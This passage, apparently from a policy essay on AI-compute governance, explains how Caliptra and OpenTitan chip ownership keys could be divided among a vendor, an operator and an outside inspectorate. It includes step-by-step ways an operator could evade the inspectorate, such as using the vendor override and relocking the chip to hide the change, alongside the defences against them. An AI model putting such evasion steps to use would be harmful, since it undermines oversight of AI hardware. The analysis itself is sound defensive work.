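| DOT_ROTATE | None; the chip stays locked | A new public code key, signed with the locking key |
| DOT_DISABLE | Uninitialised to disabled | The public locking key and an unlocking method, signed with the locking key |
| DOT_UNLOCK_CHALLENGE | None | Whether the owner or the vendor is unlocking; the chip returns a value to sign |
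| DOT_UNLOCK | Locked to volatile, or disabled to uninitialised | That value, signed with the locking key |
| DOT_OVERRIDE | Locked or disabled to uninitialised | That value, signed with the vendor's key |
| DOT_RECOVERY | None | A backup of the chip's ownership record |
| DOT_GET_INFO | None | Nothing; the chip returns its state and hashes of both keys |

The signature on DOT_LOCK shows that the sender has the private locking key, so nobody can lock a chip by mistake to a key that doesn't exist. It doesn't show that the sender is entitled to the chip. The signed data isn't specific to one chip, so an owner could lock all 10,000 accelerators with a single signature.

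Depending on the unlocking method, the owner must later sign a fresh random number, a fixed number for each chip, or one fixed value shared by all chips. With a shared value, one signature unlocks the whole fleet, which is convenient when an operator retires a data centre. But anyone who copies that signature can also use it, so an endorser should insist on fresh random numbers.

DOT_ROTATE has a similar weakness. Its signature covers only the new code key, so someone who recorded an old rotation command could resend it and restore a key the owner had since replaced. An implementation can prevent this, and an endorser should ask whether it does.

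The minimum security version also belongs to the owner. When ownership changes, it resets to the vendor's baseline, so a new owner may be able to run old firmware that the previous owner had blocked.

### One accelerator from delivery to resale

CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes how the companion controller's firmware implements the specification on Caliptra chips. A row of fuses serves as a counter. The chip has no permanent owner when the number of burned fuses is even, and it is locked or disabled when the number is odd. The owner's keys are in ordinary flash memory, in an ownership record that the chip seals.

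```
seal key = KDF( this chip's ownership secret, number of burned fuses )
seal     = HMAC( seal key, { code key, locking key, other data } )
```

The flash memory doesn't have to be secure. If somebody alters the record, copies it to another chip or restores it after the count has changed, the seal no longer matches.

Suppose the operator takes delivery of one accelerator with no burned fuses.

1. **Installing.** The server's board controller, a small computer that manages the machine, sends the operator's public code key. The companion controller stores the key in memory that survives a restart but not a power cut, and requests a restart. The accelerator is now volatile, and the count is still 0.
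2. **Locking.** The operator signs a lock command with its locking key. The companion controller writes an ownership record, sealed for a count of 1, and requests another restart. The boot code checks the record, burns one fuse and restarts the chip again. The accelerator is now locked.
3. **Rotating.** A year later, an employee who could use the code key leaves, so the operator replaces it. CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format* puts the instruction in a header in front of the companion controller's firmware. The ROM burns two fuses, which takes the count to 3 and keeps it odd, and seals a record with the new key. The header also gives a limit, and the ROM ignores the instruction once the count has reached it, so replaying an old rotation has no effect. The operator needs firmware signed with the new key for the next cold start.
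4. **Unlocking.** The operator sells the accelerator. It requests a challenge, signs it offline with the locking key and sends the result back. The boot code burns a fuse, which takes the count to 4, and erases the record. The accelerator is volatile until the operator disconnects the power. After that it is uninitialised, and the buyer can start from step 1.

CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* recommends at least 64 fuses for the counter, enough to lock and unlock a chip 32 times. The reference design has 256. Rotating the ownership key uses as many fuses as locking and unlocking the chip once. A chip that has run out of fuses can offer only volatile ownership.

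A power cut during a rotation can leave a record that doesn't match the count, and the chip then needs recovery. Adding field entropy has a similar effect. CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* warns that doing so invalidates any stored record. The inspectorate should therefore add field entropy before anyone locks the chip.

### Trust on first use

In some earlier proposals, the vendor had to sign a chip over to its first owner, and each owner to the next. Hillier and Zhang dropped this requirement because it causes serious logistical problems for the largest data-centre companies, especially when they deploy or retire machines. In their scheme, called trust on first use, an owner only releases the chip, and the next owner claims it.

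Caliptra's process for transferring ownership keys partly suits an outside endorser. A foreign buyer or an inspectorate can install its keys without the vendor's signature, so a vendor that disapproves of the buyer can't block the installation at that step. But the chip can't check whether the party installing the keys is the buyer or a thief.

| Attacker | What the attacker could do | What limits the damage |
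|---|---|---|
| A thief who intercepts chips in transit | Lock the buyer out, or install the thief's own key and firmware | The buyer checks the state and key hashes on arrival; the vendor can clear a lock |
| Malware on the board controller or the host | Install another key, or lock or disable an unclaimed chip | If the owner has already locked the chip, changes require the locking key |
| Malware that acts just after a power cut | Claim a volatile chip before the owner's system reinstalls its key | A verifier keeps the chip out of service until it reports the right key |

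Hillier and Zhang accept that the risk is higher than with signed transfers, but argue that attestation and recovery reduce it enough. They recommend that chips report their ownership state, the hashes of both keys, and the code key that approved the running firmware. The case for trust on first use relies on this recommendation, but vendors don't have to follow it.

Caliptra's double signature also stops a thief from running Caliptra firmware that the vendor never signed. The thief could still run an old vendor-signed version with a known flaw, unless the chip's fuses block it.

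If a supposedly new accelerator arrives with a fuse count of 2, somebody has probably locked and unlocked it. CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* lets a board controller read the count while the chip is in recovery, but the reply isn't signed. To check the count remotely, an inspectorate would need the vendor to include it in signed reports.

The owner's best protection is to lock each chip before it leaves a place the owner trusts. If the inspectorate is already registering LDevIDs in its own warehouse, locking adds a few commands and restarts per chip. Volatile ownership is a poor choice for chips in the operator's building, because the operator can remove the key by switching off the power.

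### Signed chains of custody

The alternative is for every seller to sign. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard Specification* (2026), which reached version 2.0 in April, takes this approach. It was developed for small internet-connected devices, but it can introduce any device to the system that will manage it.

The factory stores a hash of the manufacturer's public key in the device. The manufacturer then signs the distributor's public key, the distributor signs the retailer's, and the retailer signs the buyer's. The resulting file, called an ownership voucher, passes from seller to buyer while the device stays switched off.

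When the buyer switches on the device, the device checks that the voucher starts with the manufacturer's key and verifies each signature in turn. The buyer then signs a fresh nonce to prove that it has the private key for the last entry. A thief with the device and a copy of the voucher would still lack that key. After a successful transfer, the device replaces its ownership credentials, and the new owner can start another voucher for resale.

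A voucher would give the inspectorate a signed record of every sale before the chip went into service. But it contains only public keys, so the inspectorate would need a separate list of who held each key. The manufacturer could also refuse to sign a device over to a buyer it dislikes, which it can't do under trust on first use. The FIDO Alliance's example of the factory step still uses trust on first use, on the assumption that the factory is safe.

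Version 2.0 simplifies logistics by letting an owner authorise other sites to take in devices without sharing its main key. Support for quantum-resistant signatures is recommended but not required.

*Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne of IBM, 2018) describes a signed handover that could work between rivals. The device stores its current owner, its previous owner, a named successor and a setting for whether the previous owner can take it back. In the paper's example, the Republic of Utopia transfers a device to the People's Republic of Utopia, and neither trusts the other. The seller names the buyer, and the device rejects anybody else. The seller can keep the right to cancel while the handover is pending. After accepting, the buyer erases the seller's entry. Some of the technology is patented, according to the paper.

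An inspectorate that receives every chip in its own warehouse gains little from a signed chain, because it can examine and lock the chips itself. The chain is more useful for chips that pass through several resellers before anyone inspects them.

### The vendor's override for repairs

An owner may lose its locking key or return a broken chip that is still locked. Hillier and Zhang therefore give the vendor its own key, with the public half built into the root of trust. With DOT_OVERRIDE, the vendor can return a locked or disabled chip to the uninitialised state without the owner's consent.

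They say that vendors may, but need not, let an owner switch off the override when it installs its locking key. The published inputs for DOT_LOCK and DOT_DISABLE have no field for this, so a vendor that offers the option would need to add one. The option is also risky under trust on first use, because a thief who claimed a chip first could lock it and switch off the override, and then nobody could recover it.

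Caliptra's override is narrower and, according to the CHIPS Alliance, works only in recovery mode, which the chip enters when it should have an ownership record but can't find a valid one. This restriction does little to stop an operator, because the record is in ordinary flash memory, where the operator can erase it.

Suppose the inspectorate holds both ownership keys for an accelerator in the operator's building, and the count is 1. The operator and the vendor can together remove the inspectorate as follows.

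1. The operator erases the ownership record and any backup copies, then restarts the chip.
2. The board controller sends the vendor's public recovery keys. The ROM compares their hash with one in the fuses and returns a random 48-byte challenge.
3. The vendor signs the challenge with an elliptic-curve key and an ML-DSA-87 key.
4. The ROM checks both signatures, burns a fuse and writes an empty record. The count is now 2, and anyone can claim the chip.

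If the operator installs its own code key, the chip's IDevID and LDevID stay the same, but the chip derives a different AliasFMC key. The inspectorate will notice the change when it next requests a report.

A careful operator could hide the change. The inspectorate's code key is public, so the operator can install it again and lock the chip with the operator's own locking key. The AliasFMC certificate includes the owner's code key in its combined hash but not the locking key, so the certificate could look the same as before. The inspectorate would believe it still owned the chip, but the operator could unlock it at any time. The operator could also have run other vendor-signed firmware between two reports. The inspectorate could detect the change from the hash of the locking key or from the fuse count, which would now be 3. It should require both in every signed report.

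A buyer can prevent the override by having the vendor leave the fuses for the recovery key's hash blank, because the ROM then rejects the command. The buyer should also make sure that nobody can write to those fuses later. Without the override, a chip may become useless if its record is lost and there is no usable backup.

If the override stays available, the endorser needs to know where the vendor keeps the private key. In CHIPS Alliance's reference procedure, the board controller holds it, which may be convenient in a repair shop. In a customer's data centre, the board controller should only pass the challenge to the vendor, because anyone who broke into a controller that held the key could clear other chips' locks. The documentation also permits, but doesn't recommend, using one key pair for both recovery and debug access. An endorser should ask for separate keys, so that one theft doesn't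 expose both functions.

### How finished Caliptra's implementation is

In June 2026, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* was still at revision 0.9, and ownership transfer is optional in it. Without ownership transfer, the ROM takes the owner hash from the fuses, unless the vendor has provided another method. The inspectorate therefore can't assume that an accelerator with Caliptra supports any of the commands described above.

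The documentation is not yet consistent. According to one passage, the boot code uses the volatile code key after a restart, but according to another, it falls back on the owner hash in the fuses whenever the count is even. If the chip follows the second description and those fuses are blank, a volatile owner has no veto. The reference ROM also calculated the hash of the vendor's recovery key with a different byte order from the documented one, so the override might not work for a vendor that burned the documented value.

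The specification requires the locking key for a rotation or an unlock. A more serious problem is that the firmware header can also order either one, and the ROM relies on the firmware image's signature to authorise it. Someone who stole the code key might therefore be able to change the ownership too, if the image passed the chip's other checks. An owner that keeps the locking key offline should ask the vendor to leave this feature out of the ROM.

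CHIPS Alliance also lets each integrator of Caliptra 2.0 or 2.1 decide how to form the secret that seals the ownership record. Anybody who knew a chip's secret could write a record with their own keys and load it with DOT_RECOVERY, which burns no fuse, so the fuse count would look normal. Another recovery command creates a new record without burning a fuse, after a check on the vendor's public keys. An endorser should find out whose keys that record can contain.

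Integrators also choose whether the ROM or changeable firmware burns the fuses. The ROM is harder to tamper with, but CHIPS Alliance calls the code for burning fuses "complex and error-prone", and a mistake in the ROM would be permanent. An inspectorate could have the vendor run every ownership command on a sample chip, including the override, and cut the power partway through some of them. This would show which commands work and what the chip reports after each one.

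## Dividing keys among vendor, operator and outside endorser

Ownership transfer protects a device's owner from everybody else. Hillier and Zhang designed their scheme for a buyer who wants strong assurance that a device runs only firmware the buyer has explicitly authorised. The inspectorate has a different problem, because the operator it is checking would ordinarily own the 10,000 accelerators.

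An operator that holds all the owner's keys can use them against the inspectorate. On Caliptra, it could refuse to sign a patch and keep running an old vendor-signed version whose flaw it knows how to exploit. On OpenTitan, it could write and sign its own bootloader. The inspectorate would usually see the change in its next report, but the operator might already have acted by then.

Hillier and Zhang's threat model doesn't suit the inspectorate either, because it assumes that the machine sending the ownership commands is trustworthy until somebody locks the chip. In a data centre, that machine is typically the server's board controller, which the operator runs.

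### Three ways to divide the keys

The inspectorate could hold some of the keys itself. In each arrangement below, it has registered every chip's LDevID in its own warehouse. Its verifier accepts a chip only if the vendor has certified the IDevID and the inspectorate has certified the LDevID.

Under countersigning, the inspectorate only countersigns. The operator holds both of the owner's key pairs on Caliptra: the code key, which approves firmware, and the locking key, which authorises ownership commands. Current specifications allow this, although the Open Compute Project's procedure for the certificates is still a draft. The inspectorate cannot control what the chips run, but it can reject any report with a hash it hasn't approved.

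Under split keys, the inspectorate holds the locking key and the operator holds the code key. Hillier and Zhang sketch a similar division for rented machines. The tenant holds the code key, so the machine runs only firmware the tenant has signed. The machine's owner holds the locking key, so the owner can take the machine back. They describe this use as "still under formative discussion" and say it relies heavily on attestation.

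The inspectorate would take the landlord's key because it is the stronger of the two. Whoever has the locking key can replace the code key, but the reverse shouldn't be possible. Unlike a landlord, who normally controls the machine, the inspectorate would hold the key to a machine in the operator's building, so any command it signs would reach the chip only if the operator delivered it.

Split keys also depend on two details of the chip's firmware. Hillier and Zhang require the vendor to sign the component that handles ownership commands, presumably because an operator that could sign it alone could remove the check on the locking key. On Caliptra, the vendor should also leave out the ROM feature that takes ownership instructions from a firmware header, because that feature might let the operator bypass the locking key.

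Under joint signing, the chip runs new firmware only if a quorum that includes the inspectorate has signed it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short program for a quorum check. It hashes the firmware and goes through the signatures, skipping any from a signer who isn't on the list and any repeat from the same signer. When it has counted *k* valid signatures, it accepts the firmware. If the list contains the vendor, the operator and the inspectorate, and *k* is 2, the vendor and the operator could still approve firmware without the inspectorate. The rule would therefore have to make the inspectorate's signature compulsory:

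```
accept firmware if   the inspectorate has signed
               and   number of valid signers ≥ k
```

Caliptra has no such rule. It checks signatures from the vendor and one owner, and Hillier and Zhang leave a separate tenant's signature out of the current version of their specification. The operator and the inspectorate could get much the same effect by keeping the owner's private keys in a sealed module that signs only when both approve. The chip would verify the result as an ordinary owner's signature. Hillier and Zhang suggest a signing service through which several parties could agree on a tenant's firmware.

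The table shows who would hold which power on Caliptra, assuming that joint signing uses a sealed module of this kind.

| | Countersigning | Split keys | Joint signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the firmware | Vendor and operator together | Vendor and operator together; vendor and inspectorate, if their commands reach the chip | Vendor, operator and inspectorate together |
| Who can forge an identity that has both certificates | Vendor and inspectorate together | Vendor and inspectorate together | Vendor and inspectorate together |
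| Who can disable the chip | Operator | Operator; inspectorate, if its command reaches the chip | Operator |
| Who, besides the vendor, can block a repair by refusing to unlock the chip | Operator | Inspectorate | Operator or inspectorate |
| Status | In current specifications, partly as drafts | Extrapolation from the tenant model | Extrapolation from the quorum proposal and the signing service |

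With split keys, the inspectorate could disable a chip by replacing the operator's code key with one of its own. The chip would then reject the operator's firmware at the next cold start.

The vendor's override also affects who can block a repair, because the vendor can use it to clear a chip that somebody refuses to unlock. An inspectorate that fears collusion between the vendor and the operator should have the override left out. One that is more worried about losing its own key can keep the override and require every signed report to include a hash of the locking key.

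On OpenTitan, the inspectorate could hold the owner, unlock and activate keys and list the operator's application keys in the configuration. The operator would have more freedom than on Caliptra, because the vendor doesn't have to sign the bootloader. If the inspectorate wanted a say in the bootloader, it would also need joint control of the application keys.

### Selling accelerators abroad

Suppose the operator sells 500 of the accelerators to a company in another country. Under countersigning, the operator can unlock and ship them without asking anybody. Each chip keeps its LDevID, and its report doesn't contain a location, so a chip that still responds over the network may look as if it had never moved. A new owner's code key would change the AliasFMC certificate, but the seller could give the buyer the old key.

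Split keys help with a lawful sale. The operator needs the inspectorate's signature to unlock each chip, so the inspectorate can release the chips as its counterpart in the importing country gets ready to register and lock them. A smuggler would ship the chips still locked, without asking for the inspectorate's signature, and include firmware it had already signed. Under joint signing, the buyer couldn't get new firmware approved, but the old firmware would still run.

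None of the arrangements keeps a chip in the country, so the inspectorate also needs evidence of location, such as the time a chip takes to answer a server. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates software for this as achievable in the near term and cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain. A registered identity key would show which chip had answered.

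At present, the vendor is taking on this work itself. Stanciuc reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) that NVIDIA now requires non-US cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs to prove where the chips are with its Fleet Intelligence software. NVIDIA would then provide the evidence of location as well as the identity certificate. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026), the company announced tighter safeguards in the week that its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about chips that had reached China.

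### Losing the inspectorate's key

Under countersigning, an inspectorate that loses its signing key can recover without touching the chips. It still has its list of registered LDevIDs, so it can create a new key, sign 10,000 new certificates and give other verifiers the new public key.

With split keys, losing the locking key prevents anyone from unlocking a chip or replacing its code key. The accelerators keep working, but if somebody later stole the operator's code key, the operator could not replace it unless the vendor had kept the override and used it to clear the chips one at a time. Under joint signing, losing the locking key also stops all firmware updates.

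The inspectorate can reduce this risk by giving shares of its key to three offices, any two of which can sign. A thief would then have to steal shares from two offices. If each office has an independent 5% chance of losing its share during the chips' service life, the chance of losing the key falls from 5% to about 0.7% (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). If all three offices had to sign, the chance of loss would rise to 14%.

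### An urgent security patch

Tools like the one MacDonald and colleagues built will probably make urgent patches more common, since attackers can search the same public code. With countersigning or split keys, the vendor and the operator can install a patch on the day it is ready. But the inspectorate's verifier won't recognise the new hash, so the inspectorate must either reject 10,000 properly patched chips or accept firmware it hasn't reviewed. It could accept the new hash for two weeks while its staff rebuild the firmware from the public source and read the change.

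Under joint signing, the chips stay vulnerable until the inspectorate signs the patch, so the inspectorate needs reviewers on call at weekends. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for smaller updates, such as a change to a setting within an agreed range. That doesn't help much with an urgent patch, because a chip can check that a number is within a range but can't check that a new program only fixes a flaw.

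The operator might also not want to install the patch. None of the three arrangements can force it to, although the inspectorate can stop accepting the old hash. Petrie and Aarne describe a stronger method, in which the accelerator stops working unless it periodically receives a signed licence that states a minimum firmware version. With three-month licences, an operator could still ignore an update for up to three months. The chip would also need a trustworthy clock or a counter of its working cycles.

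### A vendor that refuses to cooperate

If the vendor's government orders it to stop serving the operator's country, the inspectorate can still recognise the chips in its register, whichever arrangement it chose. But Caliptra won't run new firmware without the vendor's signature, so the operator gets no more patches.

A chip that enforced the quorum rule itself could avoid this. With *k* set to 2, the operator and the inspectorate could fix Caliptra's published source, compile it and sign it without the vendor. They could not do this with closed firmware, because they would have the keys but not the source code. However, the vendor would lose its veto over code in its own product, and the accelerator's other firmware would probably still be closed. On OpenTitan, an inspectorate could get a similar power by having its own keys for the ROM extension installed at manufacture.

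For the inspectorate in the example, countersigning is probably the best place to start. It works with existing specifications, and a mistake by the inspectorate can't leave the chips without patches. Split keys are worth adding if the inspectorate wants to approve each change of ownership and can satisfy itself about the override and the firmware header. Joint signing makes sense mainly where unapproved firmware could do serious harm even if it ran only briefly, so that detecting it afterwards would be too late.

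### What governance proposals ask for

Several proposals for governing AI through hardware rely on an open root of trust. Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which combine a guarantee processor that monitors what the accelerator does with a secure enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. They want people who trust neither the designer nor the manufacturer to be able to audit the processor. One option is to publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. They name OpenTitan as a possible starting point for the processor, which they estimate would take 10 to 40 person-years to design. They ask for an open design, independent checks and, where appropriate, joint approval of updates. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same series, likewise calls for devices that are "fully open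 source and auditable".

Aarne and Petrie (2025) name OpenTitan and Caliptra as promising examples of open-source designs in the treaty section of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. But they doubt that publishing a design would satisfy a suspicious government, since a designer could plant a weakness too subtle for reviewers to find. They point to speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose an international review in which the designers justify every choice or, if that fails, a new design that the rival states produce together.

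They also want someone other than the manufacturer to test every guarantee processor, and observers from each major bloc wherever companies make or assemble the devices. This nearly amounts to asking for both open design and independent endorsement. Fraunhofer AISEC already does some of this testing on a small scale with OpenTitan, and it doesn't need any of the keys to the chips in use.

Work from 2026 focuses more on who does the checking and who holds the keys. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) argues for neutral third-party verification authorities, with the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do the most harm. This is in effect a proposal for independent endorsement, though the paper doesn't use that term. It calls for shared, auditable checks, which don't necessarily require a public chip design.

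Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms and repeats the recommendation of OpenTitan or Caliptra for the guarantee processor. It includes schemes in which several parties must sign before a training run can start. Ansari rates these as speculative because no prototype exists and nobody has settled, for instance, what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. The same question would arise if several parties had to sign firmware.

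*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a scheme in which accelerators need a signed licence and whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. A group of stakeholders, a regulator or an escrow agent could hold the key, and the choice matters whether or not the design is open. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) allows for approval by several independent bodies. It says outsiders' trust depends on a detailed investigation of the design, the manufacture and the way chips get their keys. An inspectorate would have to complete that investigation before endorsing a chip.

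Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, recommend a publicly funded, open research programme. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats flexHEGs as one option among several and points out that existing confidential-computing hardware can already do some of the same jobs, especially for smaller models.

The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress is considering for its annual defence bill, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, company statements and signals that reveal a chip's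 location. None of these requires an open root of trust or a second endorser for the chip's identity.

### Coercion and single points of failure

An endorser with power over firmware could use that power to extract unrelated concessions. Ansari makes this objection to remote disabling, arguing that it would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would reject. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* similarly asks whether controls built into chips would preserve global trust in American technology.

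The objection is weak against countersigning, because the worst the inspectorate can do is remove a chip from its register. The operator could then lose its licence, but the machines would keep running while it appealed. With joint signing, the inspectorate could withhold patches until the operator gave in. The operator should therefore insist on a deadline for each decision and an independent body that can overrule the inspectorate.

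The danger is greatest where chips stop working without a fresh licence, and there the signing rule matters a lot. If five states must all sign a licence, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing, whereas if one signature is enough, the chips stop only if all five refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring only one signature for licences. For new restrictions, they prefer to require every approver's signature, so that no group of states can impose rules on another. A larger group of approvers gives more protection against abuse, but it takes longer to agree and tends to be held back by its most risk-tolerant member.

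If one state can extend old permissions alone, it could agree to stricter firmware and then secretly extend permission for the old version in its own data centres. Attestation of the firmware version would expose this on chips that report, but the state could claim that any that don't report were lost in transit.

An endorser's servers can also fail by accident. *Resourced Authority* has each chip check a stored licence, so that a model never has to wait for the authority while answering users. A chip could also fall back to reduced performance when its licence expires, but Petrie and Aarne warn that if nobody can revoke the fallback version, fixing a flaw in it would require the user's cooperation.

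### Cost and liability

Countersigning needs no new circuits in a Caliptra chip that already supports field entropy and extra certificates. The vendor has to answer questions and provide records, while the inspectorate pays for its own warehouse and staff. New hardware would cost more. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would find a cost increase above 1–2% burdensome in ordinary circumstances, or above 5% if regulation required it. For the 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits are $3–6 million and $15 million.

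The delay may be the bigger drawback. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a new mechanism to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use. Adding a quorum rule to the chip's ROM would involve a similar wait.

Regulators should be careful with industry claims that such measures can't work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. His account comes from a Newsroom America article relaying an interview with MIT Technology Review, and he said that NVIDIA put nothing in writing. The conversation was about tracking chips' locations, so it doesn't show that NVIDIA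 could easily accept an outsider's keys.

Liability is harder to settle. Suppose the vendor finishes a patch on Monday, attackers break in on Wednesday and the inspectorate signs on Friday. The vendor could reasonably refuse to pay for the damage, and the operator would say it had been ready to install the patch on Monday. A law or contract could make the inspectorate liable for losses that occur after it has had a patch for, say, 48 hours. The inspectorate would also have to be liable for losses caused by signing too quickly, because if it pays only for delay, it has a reason to approve everything.

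### Rival states and a single endorser

A government that distrusts the vendor's country may distrust the inspectorate's country just as much. Rival governments don't need to agree on one endorser for identity certificates, because each can keep its own register of the same chips and run its own verifier.

Outside endorsers have to coordinate when they add field entropy, because every new number changes the LDevID and makes earlier registrations useless. On Caliptra, two rival inspectorates could meet in a warehouse, where each would fill two of the four slots with secret numbers and then destroy its own copies. Both could then register the resulting LDevID. Neither could compute its private key, even with a stolen copy of the device secret, provided that the chip's interface for adding the numbers was trustworthy. But this would leave no free slots for a new registration after a repair.

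Shared control of firmware is harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each bloc could then trust the device without trusting the other's processor. But both would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs, and either processor could shut the device down. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures from different blocs and hope the extra cost would be modest, perhaps 10% of the AI chip's price instead of 5%.

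### An operator that opens the chip

The operator has the accelerators in its own building and may try to extract their keys. Researchers have extracted root secrets from commercial processors and shown that these secrets can be enough to forge attestation reports, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes. CHIPS Alliance excludes attacks that open the chip package from Caliptra's threat model, and Hillier and Zhang exclude all physical attacks.

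The private ownership keys are safe from this attack because the chip holds only the matching public keys, but the identity keys are vulnerable. An operator that had extracted the secrets behind a registered LDevID could sign any report without the chip, and neither split keys nor joint signing would prevent it.

Ansari argues that hardware should show evidence of tampering, not that it must be impossible to break into, and compares this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The inspectorate could put seals on the accelerators, install cameras and visit the data centre to check both. Petrie and Aarne caution that people can apparently break some Cold War seals, but expect it would be difficult to do so unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's accelerators. As Rehman says of the Chip Security Act's periodic audits, inspectors have to come at random or at very short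 notice, because otherwise the operator can move the evidence first.

How much protection this gives depends on what the inspectorate is trying to prevent. According to Aarne and Petrie, an operator that wanted to develop a powerful model in secret would have to compromise many chips, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. A few compromised chips might be enough to fine-tune or run a forbidden model, and one might be enough to steal a model's weights.
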